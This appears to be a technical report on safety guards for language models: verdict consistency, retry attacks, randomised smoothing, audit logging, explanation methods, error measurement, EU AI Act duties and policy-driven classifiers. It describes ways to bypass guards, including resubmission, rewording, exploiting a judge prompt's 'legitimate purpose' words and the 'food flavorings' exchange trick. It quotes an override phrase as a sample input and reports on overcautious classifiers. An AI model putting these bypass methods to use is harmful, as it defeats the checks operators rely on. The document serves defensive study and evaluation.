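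Some of those changes came from the judge that labelled the answers. For 154 requests, one model gave exactly the same answer five times at temperature 0. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the five copies inconsistently for nine of those requests. It ran at its default temperature, so random sampling probably contributed. For another model, the judge was inconsistent on only one of 643 such requests.

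That check tested a prompted judge directly, and a few other studies have tested guards the same way. When Li and colleagues sent unchanged inputs again, Llama Guard 3 repeated all its verdicts on one task, while prompted judges changed between 4.0% and 8.6% of theirs. Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities for predefined answers, changed at most 1%. The prompted judges' rates are similar to the highest rates that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found at temperature 0. Li and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on their own machines but reached the prompted judges through a commercial relay, which may explain part of the difference between them.

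*BELLS-O* (2026) evaluated content-moderation guards five times each, mostly at temperature 0. The standard deviation of each guard's accuracy was at most 0.74 percentage points. This is reassuring for published rankings, but it doesn't measure how many individual verdicts changed between runs.

Reasoning guards seem most exposed to rounding, because one changed token alters everything the guard writes afterwards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) illustrates this with language models under several defences. When the researchers reran 700 identical prompts without random sampling, 6.3% of the answers differed, typically after about 450 matching characters. But different reasoning often leads to the same verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient* (2026) resampled one guard's reasoning, a much larger disturbance than rounding, and found that two samples gave different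 verdicts on only 2.5% of texts.

### Trying again until the guard says yes

Even a low rate of random errors matters if an attacker can resubmit the same text. Suppose a harmful text has a 5% chance of getting past the guard on each attempt, independent of the other attempts. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one success is 64%. Resubmitting doesn't help against a deterministic guard, because a text that fails once will fail every time.

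The damage from retries depends on how the errors are distributed. The table compares three guards that each miss 5% of attempts on average. An attacker sends each of 100 harmful texts 20 times.

| How the guard errs | Texts that get through at least once |
|---|---|
| Every text has a 5% chance on each attempt | About 64 |
| Ten borderline texts have a 50% chance, and the rest never pass | 10 |
| Five texts always pass, and the rest never do | 5 |

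Rounding errors affect only texts near the threshold, so they resemble the case with ten borderline texts. Random sampling also mostly affects borderline requests, but it affects more of them. In Larsen's experiment, the model complied at least once in 454 model-request pairs. For those pairs, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two.

An operator can ensure that exact repeats get the same verdict, without special kernels, by storing the verdict for each text and returning it whenever that text arrives again. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* used such a store to give each exact text one label. The store would not help an auditor who wants to recompute the verdict, and adding one space to the text bypasses it.

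Full determinism is similarly limited, since it stops attackers from gaining by repeating a request but not by rewording it. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 would again pass 64% of the time. Capping blocked attempts per account reduces both risks, although an attacker with many accounts can get around the cap.

### The case for randomness

A text that gets past a deterministic guard once will get past it every time, for anyone who sends it, until the operator changes the guard. If the guard's model is public, an attacker can search for such texts on a private copy without sending the service any requests. The same text may work only some of the time against a guard that makes random choices.

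Randomness can support a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, a guard scores many randomly altered copies of a text and averages the scores. Chen, Wei and colleagues calculated how far an attacker could lower that average by replacing a limited number of tokens (*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, 2025).

In one version, the guard blanks out each token with probability β. Suppose the original text has an average score of p and the attacker replaces d tokens. With probability β^d, the blanks cover all the replaced tokens, and the guard then scores exactly what it would have scored for the original text. The replacements can therefore affect only the remaining 1 − β^d of cases. In the worst case they reduce the score to zero in all of those, so

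average score after the change ≥ p − (1 − β^d)

Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 for their main test. Even if the original text has a perfect score of 1, the formula guarantees an average score of only 0.1 after one replacement, 0.01 after two and 0.001 after three. A guard with a threshold of 0.5 therefore gets no useful guarantee. They set the threshold at 0.000046, which by the same formula allows a guarantee for at most four replacements. When they recalculated some of their results with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the guarantee covered no replacements.

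The main test used 50 harmful requests and a prompted GPT-4o as the detector. On average, the guarantee covered 2.00 replaced tokens when the guard blanked tokens and 2.02 when it swapped them for random ones. This is close to the most to expect for such short requests, because the researchers estimated that removing about three key tokens would usually remove the harmful meaning. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole sentence.

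It is also expensive. The researchers scored a million altered copies of each request, which would cost about $25 per request at the earlier estimate of $25 per million conversations for Ettin-150M. Using 10,000 copies would cut the cost to about 25 cents, but in a recalculation on six setups, using fewer copies also reduced the average guarantee for blanking from 1.64 tokens to 1.39. The false-positive rate is uncertain too, since the researchers chose their very low threshold using harmless prompts from a single benchmark.

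Without a proof of this kind, a random guard's good test results are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues warn that randomness can make it hard to find texts that defeat a guard, even when many exist.

### Can a recorded seed give both?

Random choices in software are reproducible if the seed is known. If a service recorded the seed with each verdict, an auditor could recreate the altered copies and compute the same score. The arithmetic would also have to be batch-invariant. vLLM's documentation gives an example for text generation that combines random sampling at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed and output that does not depend on the batch.

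A recorded seed lets an auditor reproduce the verdict, but if the service chooses a new seed for each request, an attacker can resend the same text and may get a different verdict. Using one seed for every request would prevent this, but anyone who learned the seed could search for errors on a private copy of the guard, as with any other deterministic guard.

An operator could instead compute the seed from the text and a secret key. The same text would then always get the same verdict, and an auditor with the key could reproduce it. An attacker with a copy of the model but no key could not be sure which borderline texts would pass. The attacker could still find one by trying texts on the live service, and that text would keep passing until the operator changed the key. Changing the key would also change some verdicts on harmless texts, so the operator would have to treat each new key as a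 new version of the guard and measure its errors again.

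## What must be recorded for a verdict to be audited?

If a customer complains that the pharmacy's guard blocked her question, an auditor may want to know what the guard decided, why, and how often it wrongly blocks harmless questions. A log entry can show what the guard decided. Explaining why requires either a guard whose arithmetic people can follow or a separate method for interpreting it. Estimating the error rate requires a sample of traffic that people have labelled, including requests nobody complained about. Good evidence on one of these points is little help with the others. A complete log contains no error rate, and knowing that the guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests doesn't establish whether it was wrong to block this one.

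### Replaying one blocked request

The word-frequency classifier described earlier blocked the question "Can I ignore the previous instructions for my tablets?" Its arithmetic is short enough to check by hand. A log entry for that verdict might look like this, with invented identifiers:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request number | 48,213 |
| Time | 7 October 2026, 12:04:31 UTC |
| Text | Encrypted copy, and hash 9f2c… |
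| Preprocessing version | 1.3 |
| Model hash | 71be… |
| Threshold | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.6225 |
| Label | Injection |
| Action | Stock refusal |

A hash is a short string computed from a text or file. Changing a single character almost certainly changes the hash, so the model hash identifies the exact weights, unlike a name such as "latest".

To replay the verdict, the auditor decrypts the text, fetches the model file and confirms that both match their hashes. Preprocessing version 1.3 lowercases the text and removes punctuation. Each of the four vocabulary words then occurs once, so the sum is 1.5 + 0.8 + 1.2 − 1.0 − 2 = 0.5, which the formula converts to a probability of 0.6225. That is above the threshold, so the verdict is "block", which matches the log. An auditor who used an older preprocessing version that left the question mark attached to "tablets" would get 0.82, and might wrongly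 suspect that someone had falsified the log.

Larger guards need more fields in the record. Rounding can differ between machines, so the entry for an encoder should include the number format, software version and hardware. The auditor should decide before the replay how large a difference in score to accept. If the score is within that margin of the threshold, replay can't settle which verdict was right for the stated system. For a generative guard, the operator also has to keep the full prompt, including the policy, along with the sampling settings and the raw output. If the guard is a judge model rented from a vendor that later withdraws it, the auditor can't rerun it and has only the stored verdict.

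An auditor needs both the verdict stored when the classifier ran and a replay, which reruns the recorded model and settings on the recorded text. The stored verdict is evidence of what happened at the time, but it could be the result of a bug or a manual override. Replay shows whether the recorded text, model and settings produce that verdict. It doesn't show that the recorded model was the one used, because an operator who ran a different model could later compute a log entry that passes replay.

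Operators can make backdating harder by chaining the entries:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

where H is the hash function. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. If the operator gives the latest hash to an outside party each evening, that party can detect any later change to the day's entries. The chain doesn't reveal requests that bypassed the guard, so the auditor should also compare the number of entries with the number of calls to the main model. This tests Anderson's condition that the system always invokes the mechanism.

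### Explaining a verdict

Replaying the word-frequency classifier's calculation also explains its score, because the sum above lists how much each word added or subtracted, and those amounts make up the whole score. A rule list is simpler still, since the operator only has to log which rule matched and where.

An encoder's verdict is just as reproducible, but it comes from hundreds of millions of multiplications that nobody can read as a reason. Attribution methods try to explain the verdict by estimating how much each word contributed. The simplest method deletes one word at a time and measures how far the score falls. Suppose an encoder gives "Ignore and disregard the rules" a score of 0.9. The score stays at 0.9 if either verb is deleted alone but drops to 0.1 if both are deleted, so deleting one word at a time makes both verbs look irrelevant. Shapley values, which average a word's effect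 over all combinations of the other words, assign 0.4 to each verb. That is more sensible, but a 20-word text has about a million combinations, so software usually samples them, and many of the shortened texts are unlike anything in the training data. Two attribution methods can therefore explain the same verdict differently, and an auditor needs to know which method and settings produced the explanation.

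| Guard | Available explanation | Can people read it? | Does it give the cause of the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | The rule that matched | Yes | Yes |
| Word-frequency classifier | Each word's contribution | Yes | Yes |
| Encoder | Estimated contribution of each word | Partly | Approximately |
| Reasoning guard | Written rationale | Yes | Unknown |

A written rationale is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but it is also the least trustworthy, because a model can write a plausible reason for a verdict it reached on other grounds. Na found that fresh reasoning changed only about 5% of verdicts, which is compatible with this.

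### Explanations on demand

Few verdicts are ever audited, so writing a rationale for each one wastes time. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains GuardReasoner's models to replace their written reasoning with hidden states, lists of numbers that the model feeds back into itself. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, uses fewer than two such steps on average and reaches its verdict in 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for GuardReasoner at the same size. When someone requests an explanation, a separate model with about a billion parameters reads the exchange and the hidden states and writes a short one in another 245 milliseconds. The training prevents this second model from influencing the guard, so an operator can add explanations without changing any verdicts.

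The paper reports "87.73% explanation acceptability" for the 8B guard, as rated by another language model, Qwen3.5-27B. An explanation was acceptable if it broadly fit the exchange and gave enough support for a judgement, even if it was brief, incomplete or somewhat general. Qwen had also condensed the rationales used to train the explainer, so its ratings may be biased towards their style. In a human check of 386 explanations, people agreed with Qwen about acceptability 94.8% of the time. This suggests that Qwen applied the criteria as intended, but a rater that accepted everything would also have agreed often if most explanations in the sample were acceptable.

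The figure shows that most explanations were usable by that standard, but not that they describe what caused the verdicts. A control experiment in the same paper gives good reason to doubt that they do. An explainer given only the exchange, without the guard's hidden states, still scored 83.75%, even though it had no information about how the guard had reached its verdict. With the hidden states but without the text, the score fell to 58.95%. The explanations' acceptability therefore comes mostly from the exchange, and the four points that the hidden states add may partly reflect information about which verdict the explainer has to justify.

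In one failure in the paper, a user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal, presumably meaning digoxin, a heart drug that can kill in overdose, and the assistant answers that it is not. The guard labels this answer harmless, and the explainer writes that it "provides factual information without any negative implications". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fluent explanations can support wrong decisions, and that an explanation's usefulness to reviewers doesn't establish that it is causally faithful.

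Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained LR-GUARD, a guard for requests only, to imitate a teacher model called ARBITER. ARBITER writes out the best harmless reading of a request, then the best harmful reading, then a comparison of the two. LR-GUARD handles these stages in 32 special tokens that it processes in a single pass, then writes a label and, for an unsafe request, the offending phrases. On demand, a second set of weights reconstructs the three written stages. On single requests, LR-GUARD took about 0.5 seconds to produce the label and phrases and 2.8 seconds with the reconstruction included, compared with 9.8 seconds for the teacher.

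The reconstruction is an estimate of what the teacher would have written. One annotator compared 100 reconstructions with the teacher's originals and found all three stages preserved in 72. In 15 of the 100, the reconstructed comparison didn't agree with the guard's verdict, so an auditor would have received reasoning that didn't match the decision. A program could at least flag such mismatches.

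Islam and colleagues also tested whether the hidden stages affect the verdict. They replaced a request's internal values at the 32 tokens with those from another request. The guard's confidence in the right answer generally fell when the other request had the opposite label, and rose on average when it had the same label. This is causal evidence that the internal values affect the verdict, but it does not show whether the reconstructed text describes them correctly.

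To explain an old verdict, both designs need the original text and the exact model version, as replay does, plus the version of the explainer. The operator should also label the explanation with the date it was generated, because an explanation written in November for an October verdict is a new output that nobody had seen when the service refused the customer.

### Measuring how often the guard is wrong

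An operator can measure errors on samples of live traffic and on a frozen test set, whose items and labels stay the same. The operator uses the frozen set for regression tests, running every new version on it before release and looking for anything that got worse.

An overall score isn't enough for a regression test because it can hide losses in particular categories. LR-GUARD and its teacher had F1 scores of 89.09 and 89.10 on one test set. Across 14 categories of harm, LR-GUARD matched its teacher in nine, did better in three and did worse in two, including stereotypes and discrimination, where F1 fell from 86.57 to 84.85. The test should therefore also list each item whose verdict went from right to wrong. A frozen test set also becomes less useful as attackers change their methods and developers tune their guards to familiar items, so an operator has to add new items and keep some of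 them hidden from developers.

Islam and colleagues published error rates for one version of LR-GUARD on three test sets:

| Test set | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, the source of its training data | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| ToxicChat | 5.3% | 9.4% |
| AEGIS2.0 | 40.1% | 6.0% |

The false-positive rate again varies widely with the test set. Some of the difference may come from the labels, since the makers of each set drew their own line between safe and unsafe. The developers also reported these figures themselves, from one training run on public data. Published outside audits of a live guard that use the service's own logs are hard to find.

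Live samples have to include allowed requests, because labelling only blocked ones measures precision but doesn't reveal what the guard missed. Misses are rare. The imagined service with a million daily requests allows 989,110 of them, 100 of which are harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 allowed requests would contain about one miss. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps. Suppose 20,000 of the allowed requests score between 0.1 and 0.5, and 80 of the 100 misses are among them. Labelling 5,000 of these at random would find about 20 misses, and multiplying by four gives the correct estimate of 80 for that range.

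Misses are hard to estimate among the remaining 969,110 requests. Labelling 5,000 of them would probably turn up none. By a standard rule of thumb, finding none in n items leaves a rate of up to 3/n plausible at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.06%, or about 580 missed requests a day. The guard catches 900, so the audit is compatible with a recall between about 58% and 92%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the estimate of 80 other misses. Reporting only the higher figure would be misleading. The operator must also log each request's probability of entering the sample so that others can repeat the calculation.

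Averages also hide differences between groups of customers. If the guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages in English and 5% in another language that makes up a twentieth of the traffic, the overall rate is 1.2%. Measuring each language separately takes many labels, since ten false alarms in 1,000 harmless messages still leave a plausible range of roughly 0.5% to 1.8% for the true rate. The same applies to dialects, where the labels can also be wrong. An annotator who doesn't speak a dialect may mistake ordinary slang for abuse, and the operator would then count the guard's false alarms as correct blocks.

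### What European law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, systems classed as high-risk must technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't mention thresholds or model hashes, and it doesn't require that anyone be able to replay a decision.

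Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The provider is whoever puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's engineering guide to the Act, gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

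Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but left both articles unchanged. The general starting date for the high-risk rules had been 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products that EU safety law regulates.

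Most guards on ordinary chat services probably fall outside these duties. A trained classifier seems to meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machines that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. But a safety purpose alone does not make a system high-risk. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a safety component is high-risk if it belongs to a product that the listed safety laws cover and that must undergo an outside assessment. The other route to high-risk status is use in a field listed in the Act's Annex III, which does not include screening chat messages.

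The pharmacy's shopping assistant would therefore probably be exempt. If the assistant were medical software that needed an outside assessment, a guard that blocks dangerous dosage advice would probably count as a safety component, because its failure would endanger health. In a high-risk recruitment system, the logging duty would apply to the whole system, and the guard's blocks would be obvious events to record. This is an interpretation of the text, and regulators may read it differently.

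The amended Act also requires component suppliers to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs. The rule exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, so an operator who downloads a free encoder may have to compile its version history and error rates without the makers' help.

A guard can matter legally even in a system that isn't high-risk. The 2026 regulation bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. If a system could foreseeably produce such material, its provider must have reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as the runtime prompt guardrails and content classification listed in the regulation's preamble. These safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk, so a provider who relies on a guard would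 need measured error rates as well as a log.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording only inputs, outputs, times and model versions does not satisfy Article 12 for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or breakdowns in human oversight. If the pharmacy passed blocked questions to a pharmacist, then by that argument the log would also need to show who reviewed each question, what they saw and whether they overturned the verdict.

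NIST's catalogue of security controls is less specific about AI. Its audit records should establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. The entry for request 48,213 would cover most of this. The catalogue doesn't require a score or a threshold.

### Logs and privacy

A log that allows replay contains customers' text, including what they wrote about their health. Even without the text, an entry that links an account to the label "self-harm" is sensitive, and the label may be wrong. The AI Act leaves data protection law in force, so a duty to log doesn't permit keeping everything.

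If the log stores a hash instead of the text, anyone who obtains the log can hash likely messages and look for matches. A keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, prevents this as long as the key is stored separately from the log. The operator can still audit a verdict if the customer kept her message, by confirming that it matches the log entry and then running it through the guard again. This doesn't work if the guard's input also included a web page or earlier messages that nobody kept.

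The chain of hashes must stay unaltered even when a text has to be deleted. To allow this, an operator can encrypt each text with its own key, keep the keys outside the chain, and destroy a text's key when the text is due for deletion. This makes the encrypted text unreadable, including in backups, without changing the chain.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the text of blocked requests until the deadline for complaints has passed, keep a small random sample of allowed requests until people have labelled it, and keep only hashes, versions, scores and verdicts for everything else. If an allowed request outside the sample is later found to be harmful, it may be impossible to replay.

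Measuring errors by dialect requires data that can reveal ethnicity, which European law treats as specially protected. The 2026 regulation extends an existing exception for detecting and correcting bias to operators of systems that aren't high-risk, but they may use such data only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. To avoid reading customers' messages for this purpose, an operator can pay willing speakers of each dialect to write test questions, although these may differ from what customers ask.

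## Who should set the policy, and when must a guard understand meaning?

The organisation deploying a guard wants to be able to change the rules it applies (operator control) without letting the text under review change those rules or steer the verdict (input control). If the pharmacy decides that its assistant may discuss doses of a new sleeping pill, the guard should act on that decision, but it should ignore a customer's claim that the assistant may discuss doses of every drug.

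A guard can have either kind of control without the other. A prompted judge lets the operator change the policy but risks letting the customer change it too, because the policy and the customer's words reach it through one channel. With a fixed encoder, the customer can't change the rules, but the pharmacy has to retrain the guard to change them. In principle, the bi-encoder described earlier comes close to the ideal of operator control without input control, because only the operator's program writes its label list. The worst case is a guard that follows instructions but has learned only one list of harms. A new rule from the operator may have little effect on such a guard, while the text under review may still sway it. According to *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards that take a policy as input, Llama Guard, WildGuard and most other dedicated guards learned from a fixed set of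 risks.

An operator can measure each kind of control separately. To test operator control, the operator keeps the text the same and changes the policy so that the right verdict changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image guards this way, checking whether a guard judges the same image correctly under different policies. To test input control, the operator keeps the policy the same, adds an apology or a stray instruction to the text, and counts the verdicts that change.

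### The case for reading the policy at run time

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a conventional classifier is never given its policy directly. People label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier learns the rules from those labels, so adding a rule requires labeling more examples.

OpenAI's alternative is a pair of reasoning guards, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, that anyone can download. In the set-up on Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the operator puts the policy in the system message, and the guard ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The same model can enforce both a gaming forum's ban on discussing cheats and a shop's ban on fake reviews. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or changing harms, subjects too nuanced for small classifiers, and operators with few labelled examples. It uses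 an internal version, Safety Reasoner, on its own products, often launching a model with a strict policy and adjusting the policy later. In some recent launches, this reasoning took up to 16% of total computation.

Editing a policy takes minutes, but checking the edit takes longer. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that rewording a judge's prompt can greatly change how many attacks the judge catches, so each new policy needs the same regression tests as a retrained classifier.

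OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results on a test where each guard read several policies at once and had to apply all of them correctly. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%. The general models they came from scored about 32%, and the much larger GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2%. This measure is harsh because a single error counts as failure. With ten policies and independent errors, a guard that was right 92.6% of the time on each would get all ten right only 46% of the time. On two simpler test sets, both guards had F1 scores between 79% and 83%, within two points of GPT-5 Thinking on one set and about three points above it on the other.

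According to the report, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so OpenAI suggests training one for more complex risks. The guard also takes too much time and compute to run on everything. The report adds that the guard's written reasoning may describe a policy other than the one it received, so reading that reasoning may not be a reliable way to audit its verdicts.

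The same report contains evidence on input control. OpenAI trained the guards to obey the system message when a user's message conflicts with it, then tested them as chatbots. In one test, the system message forbade the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it say the phrase anyway. The larger guard resisted 73% of the time and the smaller 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the general models they came from. The guards kept a password secret more reliably, in at least 92% of cases. OpenAI doesn't recommend using them as chatbots, and a guard may behave differently when it is classifying text. Still, an attacker who wants a guard to output "SAFE" is attempting something similar, and training on policies did not make these models harder to override.

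### A judge for Singapore's public services

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a prompted judge that screens messages to public-service chatbots in Singapore. Le, Goh and Tang work for GovTech, the government's technology agency. The judge is Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose Google model, with a long prompt.

The prompt instructs the judge to read the whole conversation and set aside any framing, such as a novel or a research paper, to find the underlying request. The judge then assigns the request to a category, rates the possible harm, argues against its draft verdict and gives a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence. A program converts the verdict and confidence into one of six scores from 0 to 1, so the operator can still set a threshold.

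Le and colleagues tested the judge on 770 harmless messages from real traffic and 159 attacks that a program had refined against the chatbots. Some of the harmless messages were chosen because they resemble attacks. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Guard | Attacks caught (of 159) | Harmless messages blocked (of 770) | F1 | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
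| Prompt Guard | 25 | 37 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| ProtectAI's encoder | 63 | 133 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 86 | 74 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 117 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, as deployed | 138 | 30 | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.1 with the same prompt | 125 | 3 | 0.87 | 4.04 |

The judge's lead over the encoders is large, but the test favoured it. The judge's prompt counts a detailed request for harmful methods as an attack, whereas Prompt Guard targets only injections and jailbreaks. The prompt also has a category for harmless commands that sound like attacks, and the team had deliberately included such commands in the test. Because the team used the encoders off the shelf, the result shows that an operator without training data can get far better results from a judge with a well-written prompt than from a downloaded encoder, but not how well an encoder trained on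 the service's own traffic could perform.

At least one published result looks wrong. If the published figures are right, Amazon's commercial guard blocked 767 of the 770 harmless messages but only 59 of the 159 attacks. Reversing every verdict would have caught 100 attacks with three false alarms, so an error in scoring or configuration seems likely.

The attack program targeted the chatbots, so the test doesn't measure how well the judge resists text written to mislead it. The judge blocks "explain how phishing works" but allows a question about identifying phishing emails, because one of its rules counts words such as "identify" and "protect against" as signs of a legitimate purpose. Anyone who has read the published prompt can add those words to a harmful request. GovTech could fix this by editing a sentence, although the edit might block honest questions. The researchers also acknowledge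 that identical messages sometimes get different verdicts at temperature 0.

### Can an adjustable guard apply any rule?

An operator can give a guard a new rule without knowing whether the guard can apply it. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* examined this by testing guards on two agent tasks they were not built for.

In the first task, encoders looked for injections hidden in emails and tables. PIGuard caught 96% of those in emails and 94% of those in tables. Sentinel, another encoder, caught 82% in emails but only 2% in tables, so good results on one format did not guarantee good results on the other. PIGuard's precision figures imply that it blocked about a quarter of the harmless prompts, though Mozilla.ai judged it permissive enough with them. The harmless prompts were ordinary requests without emails or tables, so an encoder could have scored well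 partly by recognising the format.

In the second task, two small adjustable judges, FlowJudge and GLIDER, received written criteria for deciding whether an agent had called the right software function with enough information. FlowJudge had an F1 score of 0.09 and GLIDER 0.38. Three worked examples raised FlowJudge's F1 score to 0.5, but its verdicts agreed only weakly across repeated runs with its default settings (Cohen's kappa was about 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When GLIDER was given examples, it evaluated them instead of the conversation it was supposed to assess.

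The two tasks were different, so the results don't rank encoders against judges. They do show that a model can take written criteria as input and still fail to apply them, much as the compact label-reading encoders accepted new labels they couldn't use. Training on written policies helps mainly with policies similar to those in the training data. In *UniGuard* (2026), this training raised a small guard's score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark whose training portion had supplied the policies, but made little difference on two others. Long policies are also difficult. *LPG* (2026) tests models on examples that come with 13.8 rules on average, and sometimes 91, of which only a few apply.

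### Written rules used only in training

A written policy can also guide a guard without being present when the guard runs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this with its constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with a list of forbidden and permitted subjects. In the chemical-weapons version, the forbidden subjects include producing certain restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include describing common medicines and their uses.

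A language model trained to comply with any request then writes questions and answers on each subject. Other programs translate and paraphrase them and wrap them in known jailbreaks. The researchers add ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tune two classifiers on the result, one for requests and one for answers. The answer classifier updates its score at every token, so the service can stop an answer partway through. The researchers choose thresholds that limit false alarms. Leaving out the examples from the permitted list made the classifiers much worse at catching attacks for the same number of false alarms.

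The first version blocked too much: the classifiers would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. During a public contest, an estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten dangerous questions. Nobody found a single method that got the model to answer all ten in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme did find one universal jailbreak, a method that works across many questions.

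In an automated test of an improved version, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the guarded model blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 real conversations, and computation rose by an estimated 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues also tried prompting the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier, with and without written reasoning and with 32 examples. The trained classifiers caught more attacks, added fewer refusals and used less computation than any of the prompted versions. The classifiers' developers ran the comparison and used the jailbreak set to choose thresholds, but the result is direct evidence that a trained classifier can apply a written policy better than a prompted model.

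The classifiers' errors were concentrated in chemistry, the subject they guarded. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test and 26% from a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that telling advanced chemistry from weapons work takes some understanding of chemistry.

### Reading the request and the answer together

Attackers later found that they could defeat classifiers that read requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to call certain chemicals "food flavorings". The answer then looks like a recipe when read without the request. The paper's remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. This adds the missing context without requiring a policy at run time.

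The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, so the researchers looked for ways to reduce compute. In the final system, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the main model's activations, scores every exchange. If the score is high enough, as it is for about 5.5% of traffic, the system also sends the exchange to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores.

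| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then larger exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last system clearly needs less computation than the first, adding less than 1% if the first added about as much as its 2025 counterpart. It is less certain that the last system is more robust. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four serious weaknesses, so finding one is encouraging but could be luck.

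Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but that older figure came from classifiers with different rules. The fairer comparison is with the 0.073% in their own table.

### Which parts are non-promptable?

Both of the 2025 classifiers are language models, so the name "classifier" doesn't show whether they meet the earlier definition. The request classifier reads each conversation inside a fixed template that describes what to look for, then completes a sentence stating whether the conversation was harmful. It fails the definition's policy test because its input contains both task instructions and customer text. It does better on the training test, because Anthropic built the improved version from a copy of Haiku that had been trained only to predict text, not yet to be an assistant. This also improved accuracy, probably because assistant training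 teaches a model a notion of harm that conflicts with the written rules.

The answer classifier started from the same kind of copy and returns only a number. It also seems to run without the template. If so, it passes all three tests and is the clearest example of a large language model turned into a non-promptable guard.

The successor's probe reads the activations of an instruction-following language model but is not one itself, so it is a borderline case, like other activation classifiers. The second stage is a language model. The researchers reused the request classifier for their first exchange classifier, and if the final version kept the request classifier's template, it fails the policy test too. Anthropic's results therefore support fixing the policy in training more strongly than they support strictly non-promptable guards.

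### How long a change takes

Fixing the policy in training makes mistakes slower to correct. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters switched users to a weaker model if a question seemed dangerous. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that "What is protein?" triggered the switch, although the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

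Anthropic made a broader correction in August. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, then retrained and tested it. During those weeks, the classifier could still send harmless questions about symptoms or laboratory results to the weaker model. In testing, the update reduced such switches on biology questions by about 85%, though the company expected some false alarms to remain.

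A guard that reads its policy at run time would have avoided the retraining, but Anthropic would still have had to decide on the rules. Such a guard speeds up a policy change most when the right rule is obvious, such as allowing a medicine that regulators approved that morning, and less when experts disagree about where harm begins.

### One question in four conversations

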